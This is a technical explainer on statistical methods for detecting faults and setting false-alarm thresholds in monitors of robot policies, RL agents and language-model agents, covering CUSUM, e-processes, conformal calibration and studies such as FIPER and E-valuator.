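A detector that judges each step alone needs a high threshold to avoid constant false alarms, so it misses faults that change the score only slightly. Suppose a score's readings are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under normal conditions, and a fault raises the mean to 0.5. With a threshold of 3, about one normal reading in 740 sets off an alarm, but only about one faulty reading in 160 does. Adding up readings separates the two conditions much better, because the fault raises the sum of 36 readings by 18, which is three times the sum's standard deviation.

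### Wald's test and CUSUM

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945, decides between two hypotheses with as few readings as possible. In this example, a reading x is exp(0.5x − 0.125) times as likely with the fault as without it, which is a ratio of only 1.45 for a reading of 1. The test multiplies these ratios as the readings arrive. For a 5% chance of error in either direction, it stops and declares a fault when the product reaches about 19, or normal operation when it falls to about 1/19. This takes 20 to 25 readings on average, whereas a test with a fixed number of readings needs 44.

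A monitor can't stop when the evidence favours normal operation, because the fault may come later. E. S. Page's cumulative sum test (CUSUM), from 1954, starts again from zero instead:

g(t) = max(0, g(t−1) + e(t) − v − k)

Here e(t) is the anomaly score, v is its normal average and k is an allowance that pulls the sum back towards zero. For normally distributed scores, setting k to half the expected rise makes the sum proportional to the logarithm of Wald's product. With v = 1, k = 0.5 and an alarm threshold of 3, six steps might look like this:

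| Step | Score e | e − v − k | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 1.1 | 3.7 |

The alarm comes at step 6, although no single score reaches 3.

DEXTER+C, the version of DEXTER that adds up scores over time, uses this rule with no allowance (k = 0). To set the threshold, *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* records the highest sum in each of a set of normal episodes and picks a value that only 1% of these sums exceed. Without an allowance, the sum tends to move further from zero the longer an episode lasts, so the threshold suits only episodes about as long as those used to set it.

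The published algorithm also lets the sum fall below zero during calibration but not at run time. If the scores total −5 and then +5, the sum peaks at 0 during calibration but at 5 at run time. A threshold set this way is too low, so the false alarm rate could be well above 1% per episode. The paper's detection times are all for accumulated scores, so they don't show how much accumulation helped.

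### Thresholds that assume independence

In factories, engineers usually choose a threshold by the average run length, the average number of readings before an alarm. If 0.27% of normal readings fall outside the limits and readings are independent, the average run length is 1/0.0027, or about 370. Larsen, Stockmarr and colleagues (2019) point out in *Model Based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams* that this calculation fails when readings are autocorrelated.

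The standard calculation for CUSUM also requires independent readings, so that the current value of g is all one needs to know about the past. When readings are dependent, the latest one also helps predict the next. *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2017) therefore has to solve equations in two variables instead of one, even for first-order autoregressive data, and does so by simulation.

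Positive autocorrelation raises the false alarm rate of a monitor designed for independent readings. Suppose a monitor averages n readings with standard deviation σ and raises an alarm when the average exceeds its usual mean by 1.645σ/√n. If the readings are independent and roughly normally distributed, the false alarm rate is 5%. At a first-order autocorrelation of φ = 0.95, the average is only as precise as one of about n/39 independent readings, so its true standard deviation is √39, or 6.2, times σ/√n. The threshold is then only 1.645/6.2, or 0.26, true standard deviations above the mean, and the average exceeds it about 40% of the time even when nothing has changed. At φ = 0.5, the false alarm rate is still 17%. Averaging more readings doesn't lower these rates, because the ratio of the true standard deviation to σ/√n stays the same.

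The obvious correction is to replace n with the effective sample size. *Taking Serial Correlation into Account in Tests of the Mean* (Zwiers and von Storch, 1993) tested this on simulated climate data. When the autocorrelation was estimated from the same data, the corrected test still raised too many false alarms unless the effective sample size was above about 30. At φ = 0.95, an effective sample size of 30 requires 1,170 readings, more than the simulated Ant robot produces in a full 1,000-step walk.

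Another remedy is to predict each reading from earlier ones and monitor the prediction errors, which are uncorrelated if the model is right. Larsen and colleagues explain that when the mean of an autoregressive series shifts, the first prediction error contains the whole shift, but later ones contain only 1 − φ of it, because the predictions adapt to the new level. At φ = 0.95, a shift of one standard deviation raises the first error by 3.2 of the errors' own standard deviations and each later error by only 0.16. An alarm that misses the first error may therefore take a long time to go off. No information is lost, though, and adding up the later errors gives evidence at the rate expected if 39 readings were worth one independent reading.

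### A weighted test for falling rewards

An autoregressive model assumes that the correlation between two rewards depends only on how many steps apart they are, which is not true of HalfCheetah's rewards. Greenberg and Mannor instead assume only that episodes are i.i.d., and let the steps within an episode depend on each other in any way. They treat an episode of T rewards as a single vector X. From recorded normal episodes, they estimate the mean reward at each step and the covariance matrix Σ, which holds the variance at each step and the covariance of each pair of steps.

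They then ask how best to detect a fall of the same size at every step. If X is normally distributed, the most powerful test at any given false alarm rate is to raise an alarm when

s = 1ᵀ Σ⁻¹ X

falls below a threshold, where 1 is a vector of ones. This is a weighted sum of the rewards, and its weights don't depend on the size of the fall. The test can also run in the middle of an episode by using only the part of Σ for the steps so far.

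Without the normality assumption, the test is still at least as powerful as one based on the plain average when the number of episodes is large. The gain is

G² = (1ᵀ Σ⁻¹ 1)(1ᵀ Σ 1) / T²,

which is roughly how many times as many episodes the plain average needs to detect the same small fall.

Consider an episode of two steps whose rewards have variances of 1 and 9 and a correlation of 0.5. Their covariance is 0.5 × 1 × 3 = 1.5, so

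Σ = [1, 1.5; 1.5, 9] and Σ⁻¹ = [9, −1.5; −1.5, 1] / 6.75.

The entries of Σ⁻¹ add up to 7/6.75, or about 1.04, and those of Σ add up to 13. G² is therefore 1.04 × 13/4, or about 3.4. If both rewards fall by 1, the plain average falls by 0.55 times its standard deviation, and the weighted sum falls by 1.02 times its own.

The weights of the first and second steps are in the ratio 15 to −1. The second step gets little weight because it is noisy, and its weight is negative because subtracting some of it cancels noise that it shares with the first step. The test can therefore miss a fall that is not uniform. If only the second reward fell, the weighted sum would rise and the episode would look better than normal.

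The test mainly helps when some parts of an episode are much noisier than others. Greenberg and Mannor state that the gain grows as the eigenvalues of Σ become more unequal, but if every step has the same variance and every pair of steps has the same correlation, the eigenvalues are unequal and G² is exactly 1. All steps then get the same weight, and no reweighting can remove noise that the whole episode shares, such as the effect of a robot's unknown mass. G² is also only about 1.02 for 1,000 steps of a stationary autoregressive process with φ = 0.95.

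The researchers also designed a partial test for falls in reward that affect only some of the steps. It applies Σ⁻¹ to the rewards' deviations from their means and sums the lowest 90% of the results. A third version, the mixed test, runs the partial test in parallel with standard ones.

### Resampling whole episodes

A monitor that repeats a test many times has many chances to raise a false alarm. Dividing the permitted error rate by the number of tests is safe but far too strict here, because successive tests share most of their data. Greenberg and Mannor instead set the threshold by simulation, in a procedure they call BFAR (Bootstrap for False Alarm Rate control):

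1. Draw whole episodes at random, with replacement, from the recorded normal ones and join them into a long sequence.
2. Run the monitor along this sequence exactly as it would run in use, and keep the smallest p-value it produces.
3. Repeat this many times.
4. Set the alarm threshold at the value that 5% of these smallest p-values fall below.

Moving whole episodes preserves every dependence between steps, and keeping the smallest p-value accounts for repeated testing. The method works for any statistic, or for several at once. It controls the probability of a false alarm over a fixed number of episodes, so a monitor that runs for longer is more likely to raise one. The method also fails if episodes depend on each other, for example because a motor wears out.

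Greenberg and Mannor tested trained agents in three simulated environments, with 100 sequences per scenario. They allowed a 5% chance of a false alarm per 30 episodes in Pendulum and Humanoid, and per 50 episodes in HalfCheetah. The observed false alarm rates were close to 5%, even though the rewards were neither independent nor normally distributed.

One kind of change was a higher control cost, the penalty for using force. The new tests detected it in every sequence in all three environments, usually within a few episodes. The plain average, CUSUM and Hotelling's test, which checks for any change in the vector of means, all had very low detection rates. In Pendulum, the plain average missed the change even when the control cost tripled.

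Detecting smaller changes required more data. In HalfCheetah, the tests detected a 30% rise in control cost from the latest five episodes, but needed the latest 50 to detect a 10% rise. BFAR lets a monitor use both windows at once.

In some HalfCheetah scenarios, the standard tests did better with the first 100 steps than with ten full episodes. The later steps are noisier, and these tests give them too much weight.

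The weighted test failed when Greenberg and Mannor made the pendulum longer, because the rewards with the largest weights rose slightly even though most rewards fell. The partial test also failed. Only the mixed test worked in every scenario, and it never did much worse than the best of its component tests.

The method needs many normal episodes. Greenberg and Mannor used 3,000 to 10,000, but in HalfCheetah, 300 were enough for a reliable false alarm rate, and 3,000 gave almost the same results as 10,000. They also average over 25 steps, which reduces Σ from 1,000 × 1,000 entries to 40 × 40. Mittag and colleagues fitted their detectors on only 30 reference episodes, which would be too few to invert even this smaller matrix without further assumptions.

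A test of rewards cannot detect a fault until it affects them. *The Informational Cost of Agency* (2026) compared reward monitoring with a measure computed from individual transitions. Over 168 trials, the median detection delay was 42 observation windows for the transition measure and 184 for reward. However, the reward monitor was a simple threshold of three standard deviations, so this result does not show that the transition measure improves on the weighted test. The weighted test could use anomaly scores instead of rewards, since it works for any signal that repeats from episode to episode. It would then account for scores that drift upwards during normal episodes.

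### Evidence that stays valid at every step

BFAR requires knowing in advance how long the monitor will run. Another family of methods removes this requirement by treating evidence as winnings from a bet. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) describes a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets against the null hypothesis, which here is that nothing has changed. If the null hypothesis is true and the bets are fair, the gambler can't expect to make money, so a large fortune is evidence of a change.

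An e-value is a quantity that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 under the null hypothesis. A test martingale is a running fortune W(t) that starts at 1, never becomes negative and has the property

expected value of W(t), given everything before t = W(t−1).

If the left side is at most W(t−1), the process is a test supermartingale. An e-process is more general. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) defines it as a nonnegative process whose expected value is at most 1 whenever one stops, even if the decision to stop depends on the data so far.

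Ville's inequality turns this property into an alarm threshold. Under the null hypothesis,

P(W(t) ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching 1/α. The expected fortune is then at least 1/α times the probability of reaching 1/α. Since the expected fortune can't exceed 1, that probability is at most α. A monitor with a threshold of 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, no matter how long it runs or how often anyone checks it.

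Suppose an anomaly score e always lies between 0 and 1, and its expected value in normal operation is at most 0.2, whatever has happened before. The gambler can then multiply the fortune at each step by

1 + λ × (e − 0.2).

With λ = 2, a score of 0.6 multiplies the fortune by 1.8, and a score of 0.1 multiplies it by 0.8. If a fault holds the score at 0.5, the fortune grows by a factor of 1.6 per step and passes 100 after ten steps.

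Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems*, use bets of this form to test whether players in a repeated game are in equilibrium. The best λ depends on the size of the change, which is usually unknown, so they divide the starting money among many values of λ. The total is still a valid test supermartingale, and the money bet with the best values soon makes up most of it.

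A gambler who has been losing for a long time reacts slowly. If the score stays at 0.15 for 100 normal steps, the fortune shrinks by a factor of 0.9 per step to about 0.00003. The same fault then takes 33 steps to detect instead of ten. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by starting a new gambler at every step and tracking either the sum or the maximum of their fortunes. If L(t) is the factor at step t, the maximum follows the rule

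M(t) = L(t) × max(M(t−1), 1).

When L(t) is a likelihood ratio, taking logarithms gives essentially Page's CUSUM. But the guarantee no longer needs i.i.d. data, only valid bets.

The guarantee is also weaker. With a threshold of 1/α, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 1/α steps, so a threshold of 1,000 could allow one false alarm per full-length Ant walk. Raising the threshold adds little delay when fortunes grow exponentially. In the example above, a threshold 1,000 times as high delays the alarm by about 15 steps.

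Shin and colleagues applied the method to the Cleveland Cavaliers' points difference in each basketball game from 2010 to 2018. They assumed only that the difference never exceeded 80 points and that its average before any improvement was at most −1. With a threshold of 1,000, which allows at most one false alarm per 1,000 games on average, the method detected an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

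### Conditioning each bet on the past

These methods allow dependence because W(t−1) is already known when the gambler places bet t. If the expected value of the next factor, given the past, is 1, then the expected value of W(t) is W(t−1), however strongly the observations are related. For likelihood ratios, the factor has to be

q(x(t) | past) / p(x(t) | past),

where p describes normal operation and q is the gambler's guess about the fault. Its expected value under p is 1 for any q that gives no probability to outcomes p rules out.

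Using overall frequencies instead of probabilities given the past can cause almost certain false alarms. Suppose a normal sensor reads 0 or 1 equally often, but each reading repeats the one before with probability 0.9. A gambler who treats the readings as independent coin tosses might choose bets that multiply their fortune by 1.2 after a repeat and by 0.8 after a change. These bets would be fair for real coin tosses, because the average factor would be 1. For this sensor, the average factor is 0.9 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 1.16, and the fortune typically passes 100 times its starting value after about 33 steps, although nothing is wrong. A gambler who knows that readings tend to repeat could instead use factors of 0.95/0.9 after a repeat and 0.05/0.1 after a change, which make the average factor exactly 1.

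The earlier bet on anomaly scores has the same weakness. Even if scores average 0.2 over whole normal episodes, the bet is unfair during contact if the expected score rises to 0.4 whenever the robot touches something. The limit of 0.2 must then rise too.

The amount of modeling required depends on the suspected change. Gauthier and colleagues extend Wald's test to settings where the state changes over time, to check whether agents follow a given policy. If only the policy π can have changed, the transition probabilities are the same under both hypotheses and cancel out of the likelihood ratio. Each factor is then q(a | s)/π(a | s), where q is the alternative policy, so the test doesn't require a model of the environment. Detecting a stiff robot joint, however, requires a model of how the robot normally moves from each state after each action.

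A simulator can provide this knowledge even if nobody can write down its probabilities. Bortolato (2026), in *Betting against the simulator*, runs it M times from the current state, with the action the agent actually took. A score T, chosen before the real outcome x is known, rates x and the simulated outcomes y₁ to y_M. It must be positive and should be high for outcomes that suggest a fault. The factor is

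(M + 1) × T(x) / (T(x) + T(y₁) + … + T(y_M)).

With nine simulations whose scores add up to 7 and a real outcome that scores 3, the factor is 10 × 3/(7 + 3) = 3. If the simulator is right, the real outcome is exchangeable with the nine simulated ones. Each of the ten outcomes therefore has an expected share of 1/10 of the total score, so the expected factor is 1 whatever T is. A poor choice of T makes detection slower but doesn't cause false alarms. Using few simulations also slows detection only slightly. For small changes, M simulations preserve M/(M + 1) of the growth rate, or 90% for nine.

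Bortolato proves that the simulator must use the agent's actual action. If it uses random actions instead, a correct simulator can look wrong just because the agent prefers certain actions, and the fortune can grow exponentially. The simulator must also start from the current state. In trials of five insulin-dosing strategies, where participants could switch strategies, a monitor that simulated each participant from their current state raised false alarms in 2% of trials. When the simulator ignored the participants' histories, the rate was 95%.

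This method tests the null hypothesis that the simulator is exactly right, so a sensitive enough bet will eventually raise an alarm over any persistent simulator error, even if the robot is healthy. The logarithm of the fortune can grow per step, on average, by at most the relative entropy between the real and simulated outcomes, which measures how much their distributions differ. If the relative entropy is 0.001, the fortune under the best possible bet reaches 100 after about 4,600 steps, or fewer than five full Ant walks.

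A model learned from data will almost always have errors of this kind. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) uses estimated likelihood ratios for language-model agents, so it sets the alarm threshold from complete recorded trajectories instead of using 1/α.

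## Setting alarm thresholds from whole episodes

If a detector has a false alarm rate of 1% per step, the chance of at least one false alarm over 500 independent steps is about 99%. When the steps are dependent, this chance can't be calculated from the per-step rate alone.

Dividing the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of steps is safe but impractical. A limit of 1% per 500-step episode would allow each step a rate of only 0.002%, and setting that threshold by ranking past scores would take about 50,000 exchangeable steps. Ranking whole episodes takes 99 episodes and requires no assumption about the steps within them.

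### One score per episode

Conformal prediction sets a threshold by ranking a new score among calibration scores. To apply it to episodes, an engineer records n normal episodes and keeps only the highest anomaly score from each, M = max z(t). A detector with a constant threshold raises an alarm during an episode if and only if that episode's M exceeds the threshold, so the false alarm rate per episode is the probability that a new normal episode's M exceeds it.

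For a permitted rate α, the threshold is the k-th lowest of the n maxima, where

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.

If the n calibration episodes and the new one are exchangeable, their maxima are too, because each is computed the same way. By the usual rank argument, the new maximum exceeds the k-th lowest calibration maximum with probability at most (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1), which is no more than α.

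This argument allows any dependence between steps. If the score creeps upward during every normal walk, it does the same in the calibration walks, so their maxima already include the effect. Episodes can differ in length, since length is just another property of the episode. The number for each episode can also be something other than its highest raw score. Ward and colleagues, for example, smooth the scores over 50 steps before taking the maximum.

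The engineer must finish building the detector before calibrating it. A detector trained on the calibration episodes tends to score them lower than new ones, which makes the threshold too low. The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a detector that outputs random numbers would satisfy it without detecting anything.

### How many calibration episodes are enough

If n is too small, k is larger than n and only an infinite threshold has the guarantee. A 5% rate needs at least 19 episodes and a 1% rate needs 99. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses 19 successful runs per task, so its threshold is the highest of the 19 maxima.

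The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over possible calibration sets, so the true rate for a particular threshold may be higher. If the threshold is the highest of n independent episode maxima, the true rate exceeds x exactly when all n maxima fall below the level that a fraction x of normal episodes exceed. This happens with probability (1 − x)ⁿ. With 19 episodes, there is a 38% chance that the true rate is above 5% and a 14% chance that it is above 10%.

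A small test can't reveal this. The surgical study tests each detector on 20 successful runs per task beyond the 19 used for calibration. A detector raises no false alarm if the highest of the 39 scores belongs to a calibration run. If all 39 runs are exchangeable, the chance of that is 19/39, or 49%.

Ward and colleagues had only 14 normal runs of their cable-handling robot for calibration and testing. They randomly split these runs 32 times, using seven for calibration and seven for testing, with a permitted false-alarm rate of 15%. On average, their detector passed 87.9% of normal runs and flagged 95.1% of nine failed ones. The pass rate for normal runs had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points across splits, little more than the 14-point difference made by a single test run.

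### Thresholds that follow the task

A constant threshold has to be above the highest normal score in the whole task. Suppose a robot arm's score is normally about 1 while the arm reaches for an object and about 5 while it grips. A threshold of 6 would miss a fault that raises the reaching score to 4.

A time-varying band solves this. Both of the 2025 detectors described below build it with a method by Diquigiovanni, Fontana and Vantini:

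1. Divide the calibration episodes into two groups.
2. From the first group, compute the mean score μ(t) at each step and choose a scale s(t), which can be larger where scores vary more.
3. For each episode in the second group, find D, the highest value of (z(t) − μ(t)) / s(t) over the episode.
4. Let h be the k-th lowest of these D values, with k calculated from the size of the second group. The threshold at step t is μ(t) + h × s(t).

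The guarantee still holds because D, like the maximum, is a single number per episode. In the example, if s(t) is always 1 and h is 1, the threshold is 2 during reaching and 6 during gripping, so the detector now catches the fault. If the phases start at different times from run to run, the false alarm guarantee still holds, but the mean profile blurs, h grows and the detector misses more faults.

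Taking the 95th percentile of the calibration scores separately at each step gives a 5% false alarm rate per step, so the chance of at least one false alarm during an episode can be much higher than 5%.

### FAIL-Detect and FIPER

In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) introduced FAIL-Detect, which combines a score learned from successful demonstrations with a time-varying band. Of the several scores they compared, logpZO was the most consistent. It uses a neural network trained to turn familiar observations into standard Gaussian noise. The score is the squared length of the network's output, which tends to be larger for unfamiliar observations.

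FAIL-Detect was tested on four simulated tasks and on a two-armed robot that folded a towel or cleaned up a spill, with a permitted false alarm rate of 5%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs passed, was about 76% in simulation and 74% on the robot. These figures are somewhat inflated because they use the best-performing score in each setting, chosen after seeing the results.

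Xu and colleagues also added the band to an earlier detector, STAC, which measures how much a policy's successive plans disagree. The original STAC adds up the disagreement over the episode and compares the total with a constant threshold. With the band, its alarms came earlier in all eight simulated settings. In one task, where a successful run took 151 steps on average, the mean alarm time fell from step 352 to step 119. Accuracy improved in five settings and got worse in three.

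*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) introduced FIPER, a detector that raises an alarm only if the observations are unusual and the policy's choice of action is also uncertain. To score observations, FIPER trains a network to match the output of a fixed, random network on data from successful runs, and the trained network's error grows on unfamiliar input. To score uncertainty, FIPER samples many possible action sequences from the policy, sorts them into bins and computes the entropy. The entropy stays low if the policy could pass an obstacle on either side, because the samples form two tight clusters, but it is high if the sampled actions are scattered.

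FIPER sums each of its two scores over a sliding window and raises an alarm only when both sums exceed their thresholds at the same time. If each threshold alone has a false alarm rate of at most α per episode, the combined rule does too, because every joint alarm is also an alarm for each score alone. Raising an alarm when either sum exceeds its threshold could double the rate.

Römer and colleagues compared three kinds of threshold on three simulated and two real tasks. The table shows averages over ten permitted false alarm rates, from 1% to 10%, and gives alarm time as a share of the maximum episode length.

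| Threshold | Failures caught | Successful runs passed | Alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-varying band | 72% | 84% | 0.47 |
| Constant, from episode maxima | 59% | 87% | 0.45 |
| Set separately at each step | 91% | 65% | 0.30 |

In its main reported result, FIPER uses the thresholds set separately at each step and reaches a balanced accuracy of 78%, compared with 69% for logpZO. Römer and colleagues state that their false alarm guarantee does not apply to these thresholds. An alarm went off in 35% of successful runs. The band had the same balanced accuracy but gave later warnings.

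The other two thresholds also had false alarm rates above the permitted range, at 16% and 13%. These results don't contradict the theorem, because the experiment didn't meet the theorem's conditions. Most test runs involved deliberate changes, such as different block sizes, while the calibration runs did not. The network that scores observations had also been trained on the calibration runs. Each real task had only ten calibration runs, too few to guarantee a false alarm rate below 1/11, or about 9%. FAIL-Detect has a similar problem on the robot, where the width of some of its 5% bands is computed from only 12 runs.

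Without the sliding window, FIPER raised false alarms in most successful runs. When scores were added up over the whole episode, as in STAC, alarms came much later. Römer and colleagues conclude that such totals detect failures mainly because failed runs last longer.

### Robot studies from 2026

Modern robot policies can often handle unfamiliar scenes, so a detector that reacts to any unusual observation raises many false alarms. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* therefore scores how much the actions of two separately fine-tuned copies of a policy differ. With thresholds set from 20 successful runs per simulated task and ten per real task, the method reached a balanced accuracy of 72%, compared with 64% for logpZO. It raised false alarms on 19% of successful runs, compared with 42% for logpZO.

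*Robot-WATCHDOG* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) tracks the objects in a scene instead of scoring whole images. Its better-performing score measures how far each object strays from its paths in the demonstrations and whether the objects move together as usual. This can reveal a cup put in the wrong place even if the arm's movement looks normal. After calibration, the score reached a Matthews correlation (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) of 0.68 and 0.64 on two datasets, compared with 0.22 and 0.33 for the best earlier methods.

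They set their band without the "+ 1" in the formula for k, so they describe its false alarm rate as approximate. The omission matters when there are few episodes. With 20 episodes and α = 0.05, the formula without the "+ 1" selects the 19th-lowest value instead of the 20th, which raises the guaranteed limit on the false alarm rate from 4.8% to 9.5%.

Rolland and colleagues also report that α = 0.05 flags 0.2% to 3% of normal steps and α = 0.99 flags 10% to 15%, and conclude that the nominal level does not match practice. But their α is a rate per episode. At α = 0.99, almost every normal episode should leave the band at some point, even if most of its steps stay inside. The share of flagged steps therefore does not show whether the band is well calibrated.

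### E-valuator for language-model agents

E-valuator, the method that Sadhuka and colleagues developed for language-model agents, learns from failed runs as well as successful ones. After each step, a separate model called a verifier scores the agent's work so far, for example by estimating the probability of success. E-valuator then compares how likely the whole sequence of scores is among failed and successful runs:

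M(t) = p(s₁, …, s_t | failure) / p(s₁, …, s_t | success)

Because the ratio uses the joint probability of the sequence, it does not assume that scores are independent.

These probabilities are unknown, so for each step a logistic regression estimates g, the probability of success given the scores so far. If π is the overall share of successful runs, then by Bayes' rule

M(t) = (1 − g)/g × π/(1 − π).

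If 60% of runs succeed and g is 0.2, M(t) is 4 × 1.5 = 6.

To set the threshold for this estimated ratio, Sadhuka and colleagues take the highest M(t) from each of n successful runs that the regressions did not use. They require the false alarm rate to be at most α with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration runs. Even with the threshold at the highest maximum, this fails with probability (1 − α)ⁿ, so they need

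n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

For α = δ = 0.05, this gives 58.4, so the smallest possible calibration set is 59 successful runs. With 58 runs, the threshold is infinite, so the method never raises an alarm. With 100, the threshold can be the second-highest maximum.

The ordinary conformal threshold needs 19 runs for a 5% false-alarm rate, but it guarantees that rate only on average over calibration sets. E-valuator's guarantee on the same average is α + δ, or 10% in this example. In their experiments, Sadhuka and colleagues set α to 90% of the overall permitted rate and δ to the other 10%, which would require 116 successful runs for an overall rate of 5%. The calculation also assumes that runs are i.i.d., which is a stronger assumption than exchangeability.

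The tests covered six datasets of mathematics problems and general or medical questions. Two of the three agents used tools, and the third, Claude Sonnet 4, reasoned step by step. E-valuator kept the false alarm rate within the limit on all six datasets. On HotpotQA, with a loose limit of 40%, it caught 78% of failed runs and stopped 31% of successful ones. Applying the same kind of threshold directly to the verifier's scores caught only 36% of failed runs and stopped 12% of successful ones. Using the scores without calibration caught 84% of failed runs but stopped 60% of successful ones.

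Stopping failing runs early saves computation. Sadhuka and colleagues report that on one dataset E-valuator kept up to 90% of an agent's accuracy while using 80% of the tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Their detailed results for MATH, a set of competition problems, show accuracy falling from 57% to 49% with 84% of the tokens. The three verifier-based alternatives needed more than 98% of the tokens for similar accuracy. Stopping a run that would have failed doesn't lower accuracy, so false alarms caused the whole loss by stopping about one in seven of the runs that would have succeeded.

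### When new episodes differ from the calibration episodes

All these guarantees assume that future normal episodes resemble the calibration episodes. A new gripper, a new task or a retrained policy can change the distribution of maxima even if nothing is wrong.

Xu and colleagues tested robots under conditions that differed from those used to calibrate the bands. Their towel-folding robot normally started with a flat towel, but in the changed version the towel was crumpled and had a blue spatula beside it. In the cleaning task, the robot had to use a green towel instead of the white and grey ones it had trained with. With the original bands, most of the scores they tested became less accurate, and in some cases nearly every successful run raised an alarm. Recalibrating with successful runs from the new setting helped. In simulation, where the change was a camera moved by 10 cm, the original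 bands continued to work well.

Xu and colleagues note that successful runs in the new settings were often slow or jerky, so some of the alarms may have been reasonable. Recalibrating would also make the detector accept such runs as normal. *SAFECAST* (2026) instead uses targeted changes to the robot's scenes or instructions in both training and calibration to make the detector less sensitive to them.

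Recalibration is harder when the policy keeps learning, because the calibration episodes come from earlier versions of it. Collecting a new set after every update would be safe, but a robot that updates daily might never complete, between updates, the 19 successful runs that a 5% false-alarm rate requires.

### Weighting the calibration episodes

If conditions change gradually, recent episodes are a better guide than old ones. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (Barber et al., 2022) gives each calibration episode a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, chosen in advance, and gives the new episode a weight of 1. Dividing each weight by the total of all the weights gives its share vᵢ. The threshold is the lowest value q for which the calibration episodes with scores up to q have a combined share of at least 1 − α.

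In terms of false alarms, the guarantee that *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) restates is

false alarm rate ≤ α + Σ vᵢ × dᵢ.

Here dᵢ measures how much swapping episode i with the new one would change the joint distribution of all the episodes. It is the largest change in the probability of any event. If the episodes are exchangeable, every dᵢ is 0 and weighting does not weaken the guarantee.

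Suppose a robot wears slowly, so that dᵢ is 0.001 for the previous episode, 0.002 for the one before it, and so on. With 1,000 equally weighted episodes, the extra term is 0.5 and the guarantee is almost useless. If each episode instead gets 98% of the weight of the one after it, the extra term is about 0.05.

Discounting older episodes faster reduces this term further but leaves too little data. If each episode's weight is 90% of the next one's, the new episode has at least 10% of the total weight, however long the record. The calibration episodes then have at most 90% combined, which is less than the 95% needed for a 5% false-alarm rate, so the threshold must be infinite.

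With this method, the limit on the false alarm rate rises from α to α plus a term that depends on the distances dᵢ. These distances are usually unknown, so the limit is usually unknown too.

Other weights can restore the exact rate if we know how the distribution changed. *Kernel-based Optimally Weighted Conformal Time-Series Prediction* (2024) derives them from the joint probability density of all the scores. Each score's weight is the probability that it came last, given the set of scores but not their order. Under exchangeability, every weight is 1/(n + 1). In general, computing the weights requires summing the density over every possible order, and 20 scores have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders.

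Drew Prinster and co-authors showed that conformal prediction can in principle work for any joint distribution in this way, and derived practical versions for learning systems that choose their own data. Unlike ordinary conformal prediction, this approach requires knowing or estimating how the distribution changes.

For a changed policy, part of the answer is simple. If episodes are independent and only the policy has changed, an old episode's weight is proportional to

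π_new(a₀ | s₀)/π_old(a₀ | s₀) × π_new(a₁ | s₁)/π_old(a₁ | s₁) × …

The environment's probabilities cancel, as in the policy test by Gauthier and colleagues. But if the new policy is just 2% more likely than the old one to choose each action in a 500-step episode, that episode's weight is 1.02⁵⁰⁰, or about 20,000. A few episodes can therefore receive nearly all the weight. A new episode's weight also depends on actions that haven't been taken yet, so this method is better suited to reviewing finished episodes than to raising alarms during them.

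### Adapting the threshold

Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, needs no model of the change. It adjusts the level used for the next threshold after each episode:

α(i+1) = α(i) + γ × (α − e(i)),

where e(i) is 1 if normal episode i raised a false alarm and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, a false alarm lowers the level by 0.0095, which tends to raise the next threshold. Each quiet episode raises the level by 0.0005, so 19 quiet episodes cancel one false alarm.

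The average false alarm rate over a long run approaches α for any sequence of episodes, even one from a policy that keeps changing. With these settings and a starting level of 0.05, the average over N episodes differs from 5% by at most 96/N, which is about 10 percentage points after 1,000 episodes and 1 point after 10,000. In exchange, the method gives no guarantee for any particular episode. It could raise no false alarms for months and then many in one week.

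It also requires someone to determine whether each alarm was false. If the method treated every alarm as false, it would raise the threshold in response to real faults. After six episodes in a row with a stiff joint, the level would fall from 0.05 to below zero, the threshold would become infinite and the alarms would stop. Xu and colleagues suggest adjusting the level during use as a possible improvement to FAIL-Detect, but this change would need a way to avoid the same problem.

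### Testing whether episodes are still exchangeable

A conformal test martingale, proposed by Vladimir Vovk and co-authors, checks whether the calibration is still valid. It ranks each new episode's score among all the scores so far and converts the rank into a p-value, breaking ties at random. If the episodes are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The test bets against uniformity by updating a fortune after each episode, for example by multiplying it by 1/(2√p). This factor averages 1 if p is uniform.

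A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the fortune by 5, and a p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by about 0.7. Three values of 0.01 in a row would turn a fortune of 1 into 125. By Ville's inequality, the probability that a fortune starting at 1 ever reaches 100 is at most 1% while the episodes remain exchangeable.

This method cannot raise an alarm during an episode. It limits the chance of ever wrongly declaring that conditions have changed, but it does not set a false alarm rate for single episodes or identify which ones failed. It detects harmless changes as well as harmful ones. If evidence builds up too slowly, the test may never detect a lasting change, because the new episodes join the comparison set and later ones no longer look unusual.

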